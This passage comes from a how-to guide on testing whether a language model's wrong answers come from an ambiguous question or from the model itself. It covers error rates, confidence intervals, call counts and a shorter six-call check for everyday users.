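Adding the year cut the error rate by 52 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and the remaining 8 points come from the model. With only 25 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 52-point drop is wide, roughly 26 to 70 points. The last step doesn't prove that the cast list fixes the remaining errors, because a model with an 8% error rate still has a 12% chance of getting 25 answers right in a row.

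The "Johansson" answers also come partly from the model. Step 5 showed that it could list both films, but none of its answers in step 3 named both actors or included a question about which film the user meant.

The whole procedure takes 145 calls to the model, which are tedious to make by hand but easy with a short program. A second judge can grade the short answers quickly. The tester can stop before making any calls if the source check shows that the answer was right. The tester can also stop after step 3 if it produces only one error in 25, because the later comparisons would need far more runs to detect any improvement.

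### A shorter version for everyday use

Someone who just wants to know whether to rephrase a question can manage with six calls:

1. Open a reliable source and check the answer, including which version, place or date it applies to.
2. Ask the same question in three new conversations.
3. Add the detail that seems to be missing, without hinting at the answer, and ask three more times.

In the invented case, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the first three answers will be wrong. With the year added, there is a 78% chance that all three will be right. If adding the year made no difference, that chance would be only 6%, so three right answers would be fairly good evidence that the missing year mattered. A mixture of right and wrong answers would be weak evidence either way, and the user would need more runs or the full procedure.
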